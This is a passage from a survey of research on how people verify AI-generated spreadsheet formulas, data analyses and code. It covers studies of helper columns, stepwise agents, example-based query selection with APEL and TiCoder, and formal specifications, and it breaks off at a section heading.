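The ColDeco study isolated the effect of helper columns better. Its 24 participants judged four AI-generated spreadsheet calculations, two correct and two with faults that affected only a few rows. For every task, they had the example rows from each group and a plain-English description of the calculation, but they had helper columns for only half of the tasks.

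Helper columns didn't measurably improve people's judgements. On one of the faulty calculations, six of the 12 people with helper columns gave a wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 12 without them. This difference wasn't significant either, but people with helper columns were significantly less confident in their answers there. The program was a chain of conditions with the fault in the last one, so people using helper columns had to split the result four times to reach the relevant values. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that this overwhelmed people who had only just learned to use the tool and had seven minutes per task.

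Participants still liked the feature, rating it 4.5 out of 5 on average for letting them see the values. One called it a "show-your-work button". Most participants had at least moderate programming experience, so the study offers limited evidence about the people who need helper columns most.

A more recent study used a more capable model and found a similar gap between what people felt and what they achieved. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built Pista, an Excel assistant based on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Pista stops whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and writes, and an explanation. The user can then correct just that step. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version that did everything at once and then summarised its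 changes.

Participants completed 53% of the required subtasks with Pista and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, although this count includes problems that the tool pointed out. Pista had a clearer effect on understanding. When asked what the assistant had done and why, participants gave more detailed explanations after using Pista (p = .015).

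They also trusted Pista more, and one participant said this made them feel less need to check thoroughly. A participant in Kazemitabaar's study said something similar about the stepwise tool. Feeling less need to check is reasonable if the person has already checked each step properly. But someone who glances at ten small steps and approves each one may be more confident than someone who glances at a single large result, without having caught more errors.

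### Comparing values from several programs

Live values seem to have helped more in a study where people could compare them across programs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, worked with a system that repairs bugs automatically. For a single bug, it may produce dozens of fixes that pass all the available tests, but most of them are wrong. Their tool, iFix, runs several of these fixes and displays the values side by side, using colour to mark the differences.

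One of the bugs was in a statistical function that multiplied two sample sizes of 1,500 together and then by 3,001, which gives about 6.8 billion. The program stored whole numbers in a format that goes up to only about 2.1 billion, so the result wrapped around and became negative. When the program later took a square root, it got "not a number".

A programmer who sees the negative number and the failed square root can quickly work out the cause, but choosing a fix is harder. The repair system found 33 fixes that passed the tests, and all of them made the number positive. Many did this by changing the formula, which made the statistics wrong. The correct fix kept the formula and changed the number format, and a programmer had to go back to the code to recognise it.

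The 28 participants each repaired three bugs, using a different method for each. All 28 chose the correct fix with iFix, compared with 20 when they worked through the full list with ordinary programming tools. With iFix they took 7.5 minutes on average instead of 11.8, and 21 felt confident in their choice, compared with seven. Confidence and accuracy rose together in this study, unlike in those on stepwise tools.

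The improvement can't be attributed to the live values alone, because iFix also grouped similar fixes, which left people with fewer to examine. The task was also easier than the bigram task in one respect, because the list always contained a correct fix, so nobody had to conclude that every candidate was wrong.

Research on code written by people has found mixed results for live programming. *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* (Rein, Ramson and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier experiments. One with 57 beginners found no clear effect. In another, 29 experienced programmers debugged spreadsheets, and automatic updates helped on one task but hurt on the other. Even so, those who had automatic updates were more confident that they understood the problems.

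Rein and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 37 students who had used a live programming system for at least nine months. The students found and fixed bugs faster when they had live inspection tools (p = .04). Almost nobody submitted a wrong fix with or without the tools, so the experiment measured speed rather than accuracy. Participants in earlier studies had mostly been new to live programming, which may be why they benefited less. People using LEAP or ColDeco for the first time could also benefit less for this reason.

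### When the useful value isn't there

The bigram error can show up in the values only when the text contains a tie. Even then, the way the code is written may hide the important step.

This can happen when a program reuses a variable's name. Suppose the November program filtered the orders in two steps:

```python
orders = orders[orders["order_date"].str.startswith("2021-11")]
orders = orders[orders["order_status"] == "Returned to Seller"]
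```

The first line keeps three November orders, and the second keeps the two that customers returned. Both lines store their result in `orders`, so if the seller opens that variable after the program has finished, they will see only the last table. If the second line had dropped a return because its status was in lower case, the table that contained the missing row would have been overwritten. Participants in Kazemitabaar's study ran into this problem because the tools displayed only each variable's final value. A live display beside each line would still show both tables.

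A program can also calculate its answer in one go:

```python
answer = orders[
    orders["order_date"].str.startswith("2021-11")
    & (orders["order_status"] == "Returned to Seller")
]["quantity"].sum()
```

This code never names the filtered table, so a list of variables would show only the original orders and the number 5. A participant who saw code like this told Kazemitabaar and colleagues that they would just have to trust it. Other participants asked the AI system to rewrite the code with more steps, or to display extra columns alongside the final result. Tools can do some of this without rewriting the program. ColDeco splits a single expression into columns, and iFix records the values of the parts of an expression.

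Showing every intermediate value makes the relevant ones hard to find. One ColDeco user kept expanding a calculation until they could no longer tell which columns belonged to the part they cared about. A loop that runs ten thousand times produces ten thousand sets of values, nearly all of them uninteresting. ShellVis has a slider for moving through a loop's repetitions, but the user has to find the right one. iFix compares a fix with the original program, so it can go straight to the first repetition where they behave differently. Someone checking a single AI-generated program has no second version to compare it with, and usually has to know what they are looking for.

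## How analysts move between the procedure and the data

People can get an idea of what to look for from the code, the explanation or their own knowledge of the data. Gu and colleagues gave professional analysts all the evidence and observed which parts they used and in what order.

### What the analysts had in front of them

The 22 participants worked at a large software company and included program managers, software engineers and a finance manager. All had experience with data analysis. Thirteen described themselves as no more than somewhat comfortable with programming, and one of them had never written code.

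For each task, the left side of the screen showed a short request and the AI system's explanation of its answer, with the code behind a button. The right side showed the original, intermediate and result tables, which participants could sort and filter, plus charts that summarised each column. The researchers had split up long commands so that every major step had its own table.

Eight of the ten analyses in Gu and colleagues' study contained real errors made by Code Interpreter, a commercial data analysis assistant from OpenAI, and the other two were correct. To find these errors, the researchers gave 660 questions written by data scientists to GPT-4, picked 50 of the harder ones that it got wrong, and tried those on Code Interpreter, which got 22 wrong.

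The researchers told participants that an intern had written the request and wasn't sure whether to believe the answer. A longer description of the analysis's goal stayed on screen throughout. Participants could ask the researchers about this goal or the data, but they couldn't send the AI system another prompt. The researchers didn't allow this because writing good prompts is a separate skill, and they wanted to see how people used the evidence they already had.

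Everyone started with a practice task that contained an error, so they knew the AI system made mistakes. They then worked at their own pace for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud. This produced 52 checking workflows, each running from when someone began to check an analysis until they reached a verdict or gave up. The analysis was wrong in 39 of them.

### Two kinds of checking

Analysts do procedure-oriented checking to find out what the AI did, and data-oriented checking to find out whether the data make sense. The distinction depends on the analyst's aim, so either kind can involve reading code or looking at data. For example, an analyst who opens a filtered table to confirm that the filter worked is checking the procedure, while one who reads the code to trace a strange value in a table is checking the data.

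Two of the researchers rewatched the recordings, labelled each stage of every workflow, and marked each point at which someone noticed a possible problem. Of the 52 workflows, 41 began with the procedure, but in 35 of those 41, people were already using the tables to help them follow it.

In 31 cases, participants noticed an issue but did not immediately reach a verdict. They continued with data-oriented checking in 17 of these cases and procedure-oriented checking in the other 14. Gu and colleagues conclude that analysts tend to start with the procedure and shift to the data once something looks wrong.

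Their appendix lists all 52 workflows, and a count of these suggests a looser pattern. Of the 31 issues, 25 came up while the person was checking the procedure. The person then switched to the data 13 times and stayed with the procedure 12 times.

Reading the procedure still seems suited to finding possible errors, and inspecting the data to testing whether they matter. Someone who follows the procedure sees the AI system's choices, such as a filter or a way of grouping rows, and may suspect that one is wrong. Whether that choice affects this particular answer often depends on what the tables contain, so the analyst can check the data to find out. But sometimes the analyst can reject the answer without opening a table, for example when the goal is to count products and the code counts units.

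### The missing brand

One request was for the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. Code Interpreter left out products whose brand was "Nivea Men".

A software engineer read the procedure first and noticed that it didn't account for Nivea Men. The engineer couldn't tell from the procedure alone how much this mattered, so they filtered the original table for the brand Nivea and spot-checked individual products, which confirmed the error.

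A data scientist took more steps to find the same error. They also started with the procedure, but then saw in the original table that more than five products had the top rating of 5, while the AI system's top five included products with lower ratings. To find out why, they checked the intermediate tables and the code that had produced the result, and found that the catalogue had a second Nivea brand.

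A top five with ratings slightly below 5 is plausible, so the result table wouldn't have looked odd on its own. The data scientist noticed the problem by comparing the table with the original data, and then needed the code to explain it. All four people who checked this analysis noticed an issue.

### Flights counted by booking rows

Another request was for the city with the most incoming flights, and how many of those flights each airline had with one week left until departure. Code Interpreter applied its filters in the wrong order. It also counted rows in a table of bookings instead of distinct flight codes, so a flight that appeared in 30 rows was counted as 30 flights.

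A data analyst read only the explanation at first and noticed that the steps were in the wrong order. Finding a second mistake required both the code and the data. The analyst followed the code with the tables open, suspected that it had failed to group rows by flight code, and confirmed this by looking at the final table.

A technology strategist became suspicious because the answer implied about 2,800 flights in a day, which seemed too many for one city. The strategist knew roughly how many flights were plausible before looking at how the AI system had counted them.

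A software engineer who was very comfortable with code accepted the same analysis. The engineer doubted the result table at first because it contained so little information, but then compared the explanation and the code with the data and decided that the answer looked "more or less correct". The explanation, code and data were consistent with one another, but none of them showed how many flights there should have been.

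### When the data confirm a mistake

The third case involved the question about November returns, where the AI system counted units and the goal was to count distinct products. A program manager who was used to large spreadsheets checked the answer by these steps:

1. The manager went through the original table by hand.
2. To work out what the result should look like, the manager used the AI system's explanation and code.
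3. The result table matched this expectation, so the manager concluded that the analysis was correct.

Gu and colleagues classify all of this check as data-oriented, but the manager took the expectation from the same procedure that had produced the result. As long as the code ran properly, the two had to agree, whether "items" meant products or units.

Two checks are independent if an error that passes the first is no more likely to pass the second. If checking the procedure and checking the data each miss 40% of errors, and the checks are independent, an error gets past both 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But if the analyst uses the first check to decide what the second should show, the second will miss everything the first missed, and the combined figure will stay at 40% even though the analyst feels they have checked twice.

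The manager could have made the second check independent by working out the expected result from the written goal. Counting the distinct product codes among the November returns would have given a different number from the AI system's, and the manager could have done this without understanding the code.

A check can also be useless because the faulty calculation always passes it. In another task, the percentages for each language should have added up to 100 across film genres. Code Interpreter divided by the wrong totals, so the percentages for each genre added up to 100 across languages instead. A finance manager said it would be reassuring to see a genre's percentages add up to 100, but the error guaranteed that they would.

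Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, recommend showing people separately calculated views of the data. In their study, two people asked ChatGPT for charts of film budgets and earnings over time and got nearly identical designs with opposite trends. One chart used yearly averages and the other yearly totals. Neither person knew about the other chart, but anyone who saw both would have wanted to know why they differed. Lee and colleagues also warn that two views can agree and still both be wrong.

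This applies to people's own expectations too. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial mistakes. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer is a good habit, but it can't reveal an error that the person and the AI share.

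### How often they were right

After each task, participants said whether they thought the analysis was wrong. Gu and colleagues don't report how many of these verdicts were correct. Their appendix uses the same label for confirming an error and for deciding there wasn't one, so it shows only that three of the 52 workflows ended without a verdict.

It does record whether the person noticed a possible issue along the way. Grouping the workflows by the kind of error in the analysis gives the following counts:

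| Error in the analysis | Workflows | Person noticed an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Misread data | 14 | 13 |
| Faulty calculation | 10 | 6 |
| Misread request | 10 | 5 |
| Misread data and faulty calculation | 5 | 4 |
| No error | 13 | 6 |

People noticed an issue in 28 of the 39 workflows where the analysis was wrong, though not necessarily the actual error. They also noticed issues in almost half of the workflows where the analysis was correct. A suspicion was therefore only weak evidence that the analysis was wrong, so it makes sense to test it before rejecting the answer.

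In ten workflows, the person judged a wrong analysis without noticing any issue. Gu and colleagues describe two of these as mistakes: the program manager's check of the November returns and the software engineer's check of the flights. In the other eight, the person may well have accepted the wrong analysis too, but the labels are not enough to tell.

Participants noticed issues most reliably when the AI system had misread the data. This is to be expected, since they could see every table, and those tables can all look fine when the system has misread the request instead. But there were only two or three analyses of each main kind, so the differences could reflect how hard those particular analyses were to check.

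The AI system sometimes helped by stating its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, it stated that it was assuming a column called "2021" contained each hotel's rank in that year. The column was actually a yes-or-no marker. Five of the six people who checked this analysis noticed an issue, and at least two objected to how a column had been interpreted. Gu and colleagues had the impression that people found errors faster when the AI system stated such assumptions, though they didn't deliberately vary whether it did.

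### Programmers, data people and SQL users

People tended to begin with what they knew best. One software engineer wanted to go straight to the code, and another compared the task to a code review. A program manager and self-described "data guy" preferred to look at the numbers. Another, with a background in finance and accounting, went back and forth between all the tables to work out what the merged table should contain.

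Several people who didn't know Python could still recognise operations such as filtering and grouping, because they knew SQL or the programming language built into Microsoft Office. A technology strategist with no Python experience planned the analysis in SQL, then compared this plan with the AI system's explanation and the comments in its code.

Planning the steps first also makes the check more independent, because the analyst's expectations don't come from the AI system. In another task, the data analyst who had found both flight errors listed the necessary steps before reading the procedure closely, and then realised that the AI system had left out an average.

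People who couldn't follow the code were less confident, and some also distrusted the tables. One preferred the original data to the intermediate tables because it wasn't clear how the AI system had filtered them. Another ignored the summary charts for a similar reason, although the interface generated those charts by fixed rules. The intermediate tables came from the AI system's code and could contain its mistakes. Labelling the two differently in the interface would help people decide which to trust.

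Neither background reliably protected against errors. The engineer who accepted the flight count could read the code, and the manager who accepted the count of returns had experience with data.

### What the study leaves open

The study was qualitative and meant to describe how people check. All participants had the code, the explanation and the tables, and chose which to use. If those who relied on tables had found more errors, the reason could have been that tables are better evidence or that better analysts prefer them.

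*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites the study as evidence that inspecting data by eye works, and also cites another study which found that doing so made people overconfident. The workflows contain examples of both outcomes, but it's impossible to say which was more common without the verdicts.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* reports an experiment comparing kinds of evidence. Ninety people rated ten statements, four of them wrong, about an online shop's visitors on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Thirty people saw only the statements, 30 also saw the code and its printed output, and 30 saw the steps of the analysis with their results.

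| Evidence shown | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps and results | 2.79 | −2.17 |

When people saw no evidence, they rated the wrong statements at least as highly as the correct ones. Seeing the code helped people tell them apart, and seeing the steps with their results seemed to help much more. But for wrong statements, the display of steps also marked the error in red, and the code display did not. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the data from the effect of being told where the mistake is.

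Participants who saw the code could also make the program manager's mistake. Two of the wrong statements came from code that lacked a filter, so a figure for all visitors was presented as one for visitors aged 45 to 70. The statements matched the output because both had the same error. One participant who saw the code judged the statements accurate because they mostly matched the outputs.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals read explanations of the procedure behind AI-generated analyses, without seeing the code or any tables. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus, but participants did not consistently find any of the flaws. The study had no comparison group that saw tables, but some participants asked for concrete data because they found the explanations unconvincing.

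Participants in Gu and colleagues' study were also checking someone else's analysis of unfamiliar data. Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists using Claude Science, an AI tool from Anthropic, on their own tissue images, with no limit on prompts. All ten inspected images to check its work, and all said that an explanation and code wouldn't be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see.

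The biologists could use knowledge that an outsider wouldn't have had. One agreed with a warning about part of an image because they remembered that the relevant antibody hadn't worked. Another suspected an error, compared the output with the original image and their own earlier result, and found that the AI had been right.

Such knowledge can also help people explain an error away. When the AI tool flagged some unusually large cells, one biologist attributed their size to the type of tissue. The real cause was the unsuitable method the tool had chosen for finding cell edges. Hugie and colleagues didn't check the analyses for correctness, so they can't say whether the biologists' familiarity with their data led to better verdicts overall.

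The biologists also had to put effort into getting their evidence. One needed 24 minutes to open an image viewer after the first attempt failed, whereas Gu and colleagues had prepared every table in advance. People with less time or patience might have relied on the explanation instead.

Finally, Gu and colleagues asked people to check, whereas Lee and colleagues asked 20 people with no training in data analysis or visualisation to make charts with ChatGPT and write down what they learned from them. There was no time limit, and several participants said they didn't fully trust the system, but the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data behind a chart in 60 sessions.

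## Judging code by chosen examples and tests

The analysts in Gu and colleagues' study checked each program on the data that came with it. A mistake that doesn't affect those data won't show up in any table. A person can find such a mistake by running the program on a small input that would expose it. They need to know what the output should be for that input, but they don't need to understand the code.

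### Two students called Alice

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) discuss a request to a school database: "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." Two SQL queries look like reasonable answers. The "name query" makes one list of dog owners' first names and another of cat owners' first names, then returns the names on both lists. The "student query" finds the students who own both kinds of pet and returns their first names.

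Even an expert could miss the difference when reading the code, but a tiny database makes it obvious. This one adds a third student, Ben, to Zhong and colleagues' example:

| Student | Pets |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | dog |
| Alice Smith | cat |
| Ben Lee | cat, dog |

The name query returns Alice and Ben, while the student query returns only Ben. Anyone who reads the table can see that neither Alice owns both kinds of pet, so the name query must be wrong. The table is a distinguishing input because the two queries give different outputs on it. If it contained only one of the Alices, both queries would return Ben, and the person's answer wouldn't help choose between them.

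Zhong and colleagues built APEL, a system that finds such databases automatically and uses people's answers to choose a query. It handles each request as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate queries. Zhong and colleagues used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, to write 4,000 per request. They treated queries as equivalent if they returned the same results on 1,000 random databases, and kept the 16 most common groups.
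2. Each group receives a prior probability based on how often the model produced it.
3. APEL searches for a small database on which the likely candidates disagree.
4. The person sees the request, the database and up to six possible outputs, and picks the right output or "none of the above".
5. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that return the chosen output and lowers the others.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to twice more, but stops early if one candidate's probability exceeds 0.9 or it can't find another useful database. It then returns the most probable candidate.

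### What one answer is worth

People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a query as soon as someone's answer contradicts it. Instead, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

```text
new p(s) = p(s) × p(r | s(i)) / Σ p(s′) × p(r | s′(i))
```

Here *s* is a candidate query, *i* is the database, *s(i)* is the query's output and *r* is the output the person picks. The term p(r | s(i)) is the probability that the person would pick *r* if *s(i)* were the right output. The sum runs over all the candidates.

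Suppose the name query has a prior of 0.6, the student query has a prior of 0.4, and the person picks the right output 90% of the time. They look at the table above and pick "Ben", which is the student query's output. The student query's new probability is

```text
(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86
```

A single answer from a fallible person has reversed the model's ranking of the queries. A second answer in favour of the student query would raise that query's probability to about 0.98 if the person's mistakes on the two questions are independent. But someone who has misunderstood the request may well make the same mistake twice, which would make the second answer weaker evidence.

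APEL also has to decide which database to show. It measures its uncertainty about the right query as entropy, in bits:

```text
H(p) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)
```

Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a database is the amount by which the person's answer will reduce the entropy on average:

```text
IG(i) = H(p) − Σ p(r) × H(p after answer r)
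where p(r) = Σ p(s) × p(r | s(i))
```

With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy before the question is 0.97 bits. The person can give two answers:

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Student query's new probability | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.59 bits |
| Alice and Ben | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.36 bits |

The remaining entropy averages 0.46 bits, so the question yields about 0.51 bits of information on average. If the person never made mistakes, it would yield the full 0.97 bits. A database with only one Alice would yield no information. APEL picks the database with the highest expected information gain it can find, then searches again after each answer using the new probabilities.

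### Why the database has to be small

The question about the two Alices is easy because the table has only three rows. APEL uses the number of records as a rough measure of effort, allows at most 30, and chooses the smaller of two equally informative databases. It first generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records at random, trying up to 20 deletions to find one that doesn't reduce the expected gain.

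Zhong and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a computer answered every question correctly. APEL's databases contained a total of about 10 records per request across all questions. The sample databases that came with the requests averaged 33,295 records, far too many for anyone to work out the right answer by hand.

APEL chose the right query for 91% of the requests in this simulation, compared with 86% when the simulated person answered one question about the large sample database. When APEL was also limited to one question, its accuracy was 81%. A large database can separate more candidates at once, so it may take several small ones to separate as many.

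Small artificial databases can also confuse people. APEL copies values from real data because people had trouble with random strings and with tables that put the United States in Asia. If no two people in the sample data share a name, APEL creates such a pair only when it can't otherwise find a useful database. But the name query's mistake shows up only when two students share a name, so the inputs that expose an error may be the ones people find strange. Zhong and colleagues explained in their training video that two people can have the same name.

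### Non-programmers and database experts

Eleven university students then used APEL on 240 requests. None had or was pursuing a computer science degree, and none had used SQL. The requests came from Spider, a public dataset in which database experts had written a query for each request. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about databases with about eight records.

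| Source of the query | Correct |
|---|---|
| Codex's most probable query | 59% |
| Original expert annotators | 75% |
| APEL with non-programmers | 75% |
| Right query among APEL's candidates | 88% |

The students picked the right output 72% of the time, so APEL benefited from combining several people's answers and giving less weight to people who seemed unreliable. When Zhong and colleagues used only one randomly chosen student per request and eliminated the queries that student's answers contradicted, accuracy fell to 67%. Someone checking their own code usually has nobody to pool answers with, but they know what they meant. The students had to interpret other people's requests, such as one that asked how many friends Kyle had when the database contained two Kyles.

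The tie with the experts should be read with caution because two of the researchers used APEL themselves to establish the right answers, which may have favoured it. They corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries, but they kept the original query whenever the request was ambiguous, and the dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. The experts also had no model to suggest queries. They did better than APEL on easy requests (93% against 83%) and worse on hard ones (63% against 73%).

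Many of the experts' mistakes involved cases they had probably not considered. Their query for the youngest person returned only one name even if several people tied for youngest. Their count of concerts per singer left out singers who had given none. In a small database that includes a tie or a singer without concerts, the right output is easy to see.

### Two ways to ask about a test

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried a similar approach with people who could program. In their system, TiCoder, a language model writes several candidate Python functions and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and scores it by how evenly it divides them:

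```text
score(t) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)
```

A test that half of the candidates pass scores 1, and either answer from the user will eliminate half of them. A test that all of them pass scores 0. This scoring is simpler than APEL's method because it gives every remaining candidate the same weight and assumes the user's answers are right.

TiCoder can present a test to the user in two ways. Suppose the function should find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list. In the pass/fail version, the user sees the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the output 0 and says whether that output is right. In the output version, the user sees only the list and supplies the output.

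Fifteen developers took part in the study, nine of them from universities. Each did three tasks, one with each version of TiCoder and one with an assistant that only listed five candidate functions. One function was correct, and the other four contained real mistakes by GPT-3.5. With TiCoder, participants answered questions about two tests and then chose from the remaining functions. They could run the code in every condition.

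| | No questions | Pass/fail version | Output version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation of the code | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.46 | 28.00 | 29.52 |
| Time in seconds | 327.7 | 284.15 | 253.88 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.92 | 15.88 |

The pass/fail version improved people's judgements (p = .001), but the output version's smaller improvement could be due to chance. Both versions reduced cognitive load, measured by combining participants' own ratings of things like mental demand, effort and stress. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant.

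Some of the improvement probably came from having fewer functions to choose from. If participants answered correctly, TiCoder left them with three or four candidates, including the right one, so even a random guess would have been more likely to succeed.

But the mistakes people made without TiCoder suggest that the choice of input matters too, because running code is little help to someone who can't think of an input that would break it. On a task about text with underscores, two participants wrote their own tests but still picked a wrong function because none of the tests exposed its bug. On another task, two participants tested only the functions they already suspected were right.

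The output version led to more mistakes on unusual cases. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half the participants answered 3, apparently forgetting that the count starts at 0. TiCoder then eliminated the correct function, so these participants could succeed only by rejecting all the remaining functions. APEL would have made the correct function less probable but kept it as a candidate.

Everyone who saw the proposed output of 0 accepted it, so it may be easier to recognise the right output than to produce it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some people might also have accepted a wrong output of 3. On the underscore task, however, participants rejected a wrong test that treated "Hello_world" as all lower case.

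On a set of 427 short Python problems, GPT-4's first choice was right 67% of the time. In a simulation with perfect answers, one pass/fail question raised this to 82%, and one question asking for the correct output raised it to 85%, because a correct output rules out more candidates than "fail" does. Because such simulations assume perfect answers, they can't show which kind of question will work best with real people.

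### Errors that survive the questions

A person can't choose the right program if it isn't among the candidates, which was the case for 12% of the requests in Zhong and colleagues' human study. The person may notice that every output is wrong and pick "none of the above", but only if the outputs on that database reveal the errors. If all the candidates share a misunderstanding, there may be no disagreement to ask about. In the November returns example, if the model always treats "items" as units, no candidate will count products, so the system won't look for an input that separates the two readings.

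A similar problem arises when a model gives the wrong program a high probability. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, analyse a method like APEL's that stops as soon as one group of equivalent programs has a probability above 0.5. With the priors above, it would accept the faulty name query, which has a probability of 0.6, without asking any questions. When they tested six open-weight models, the group each model rated most probable was right far less often than its probability suggested.

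Stopping later means asking more questions, but not necessarily many. Chan and Cotterell prove that if every answer is correct and provides at least one bit of information, their method stops after at most four questions when the right program starts with a probability of 1/16, and after at most ten when it starts at 1/1,024. In practice, a question this informative may not exist, and people don't always answer correctly.

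Even the right answers to every question say little about inputs that nobody tried. Chan and Cotterell give a limit for random testing. Suppose a program agrees with the right one on all of *N* randomly drawn inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further inputs from the same source is at most

```text
(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N
```

where *p* is the program's prior probability. For a program with a prior of 0.01 that agrees on 256 inputs, this gives an error rate of at most 3%, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for tidying up a mailing list. But it's an average over typical inputs, so a program could still fail every time two students share a name, if that rarely happens.

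In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested three existing methods that choose questions from a fixed set of inputs. Although the right program was always among the candidates and a computer answered the questions correctly, the methods failed on about 23% of the tasks with tables and structured text and about 15% of those with images. Most of these failures occurred because a wrong program gave the same outputs as the right one on every input in the set.

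Socrates, a tool by Barnaby and colleagues, asks the user about a whole class of inputs at once. For example, if a table contains several rows for the same user, it might ask whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. The answer applies to every table of that kind. When every answer was correct, Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks. However, it has to work out mathematically what each candidate program does, and Barnaby and colleagues tested it only on small special-purpose languages.

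Eighteen computer science students also answered these general questions more accurately than questions about specific inputs (88.5% versus 64.1%). The specific questions often required them to type out a table or find objects in a photo, so the difference may again be because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

For some programs, nobody knows the right output even for a small input. Fakhoury and colleagues mention a test for the 100th prime number, and someone checking a simulation or a statistical model may be unable to work out what it should return. Other inputs have no right output, such as an empty list given to a function that calculates an average. TiCoder's design includes an "undefined" answer for these, which eliminates no candidate programs.

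Users may also discover that they haven't decided what they want. In a study of *PleaSQLarify* (2026), an interface that displays different interpretations of a database request, 12 participants used it to recognise interpretations they might otherwise have missed. This is useful even if the user then needs time to think about the answer.

A person's answer about the outputs is valuable because the person knows what the request was for. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) reviews methods that do without that answer, either by having a model write the expected outputs or by choosing the output that most candidates produce. These methods fail when the expected outputs are wrong or when most candidates make the same mistake. A coding agent that writes tests for its own code can fail in the same way.

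### Approving formal statements of intent

An example specifies what the code should do for one input. Lahiri argues that users should also approve more general statements, a process he calls intent formalization. An AI system translates the request into statements a computer can check, the user confirms that they match the intended behavior, and software checks the code against them. These range from single tests and postconditions to logical specifications, which let a computer prove that the code is right for every possible input.

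In Lahiri's example about removing duplicates, the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4. He expresses this as two postconditions, which can be rewritten as two loops:

```python
for n in output:
    assert original.count(n) == 1

for n in original:
    if original.count(n) == 1:
        assert n in output
```

The first loop requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original list to be in the output. Together they rule out, for any list, the program that keeps one copy of each number.

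The two conditions also hold for some results that the user wouldn't want, such as 4, 3, 1, which is in a different order, and 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a new duplicate. A user who approved the conditions would probably not notice this, because they seem to match what the user meant.

Lahiri describes a similar oversight by experts, who had given a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every shared element. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

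He acknowledges that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so his proposal assumes that users can recognise their intention in a formal statement and notice what it leaves out. His main evidence about users is the TiCoder study, whose participants he describes as professional developers, although most were from universities. They judged single inputs and outputs, so their success doesn't show that people can judge general statements. Programmers did badly at this in a later experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

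People still have to make this judgement even as proofs improve. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes translating what people want into the right specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that code can provably meet a specification that misrepresents what the user wants.

For *AuXSpec* (2026), people reviewed 300 reference problems used to test how well models write specifications. Fourteen had faulty specifications. In nine of these, a theorem about the specification had already passed as proved, and only the human review revealed that the theorem was about the wrong statement. The reviewers missed two faults that someone found while trying to prove the theorem.

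Examples can help check a specification as well as a program. Lahiri suggests testing whether the specification accepts outputs known to be right and rejects altered versions of them. If the user has confirmed that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, software can change the output to 1, 1, 3, 4 and find that it still satisfies the specification's two postconditions. The user can then decide whether that output is acceptable without reading either condition. This works only if the software tries an alteration that exposes a flaw in the specification, and Lahiri considers it an open problem to generate the kinds of mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

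## Explanations in plain language

People who can't read a program or a postcondition can still read an explanation in English, but whether it helps them find errors depends first on where the text comes from.

Fixed rules can translate code into English piece by piece. The text then follows the code even when the code is wrong, so the error appears in the text too. A language model writes more freely, and may describe what the code was meant to do. Suppose the November returns program contained this function:

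```python
def count_returned_products(returned):
    return returned["quantity"].sum()
```

A model might summarise the function as "counts the products that customers returned". The seller wanted that count, but the function adds up units instead. An explanation generated by fixed rules would probably repeat the misleading name too, but it would also have to mention the quantity column.

### How fixed rules turn a query into sentences

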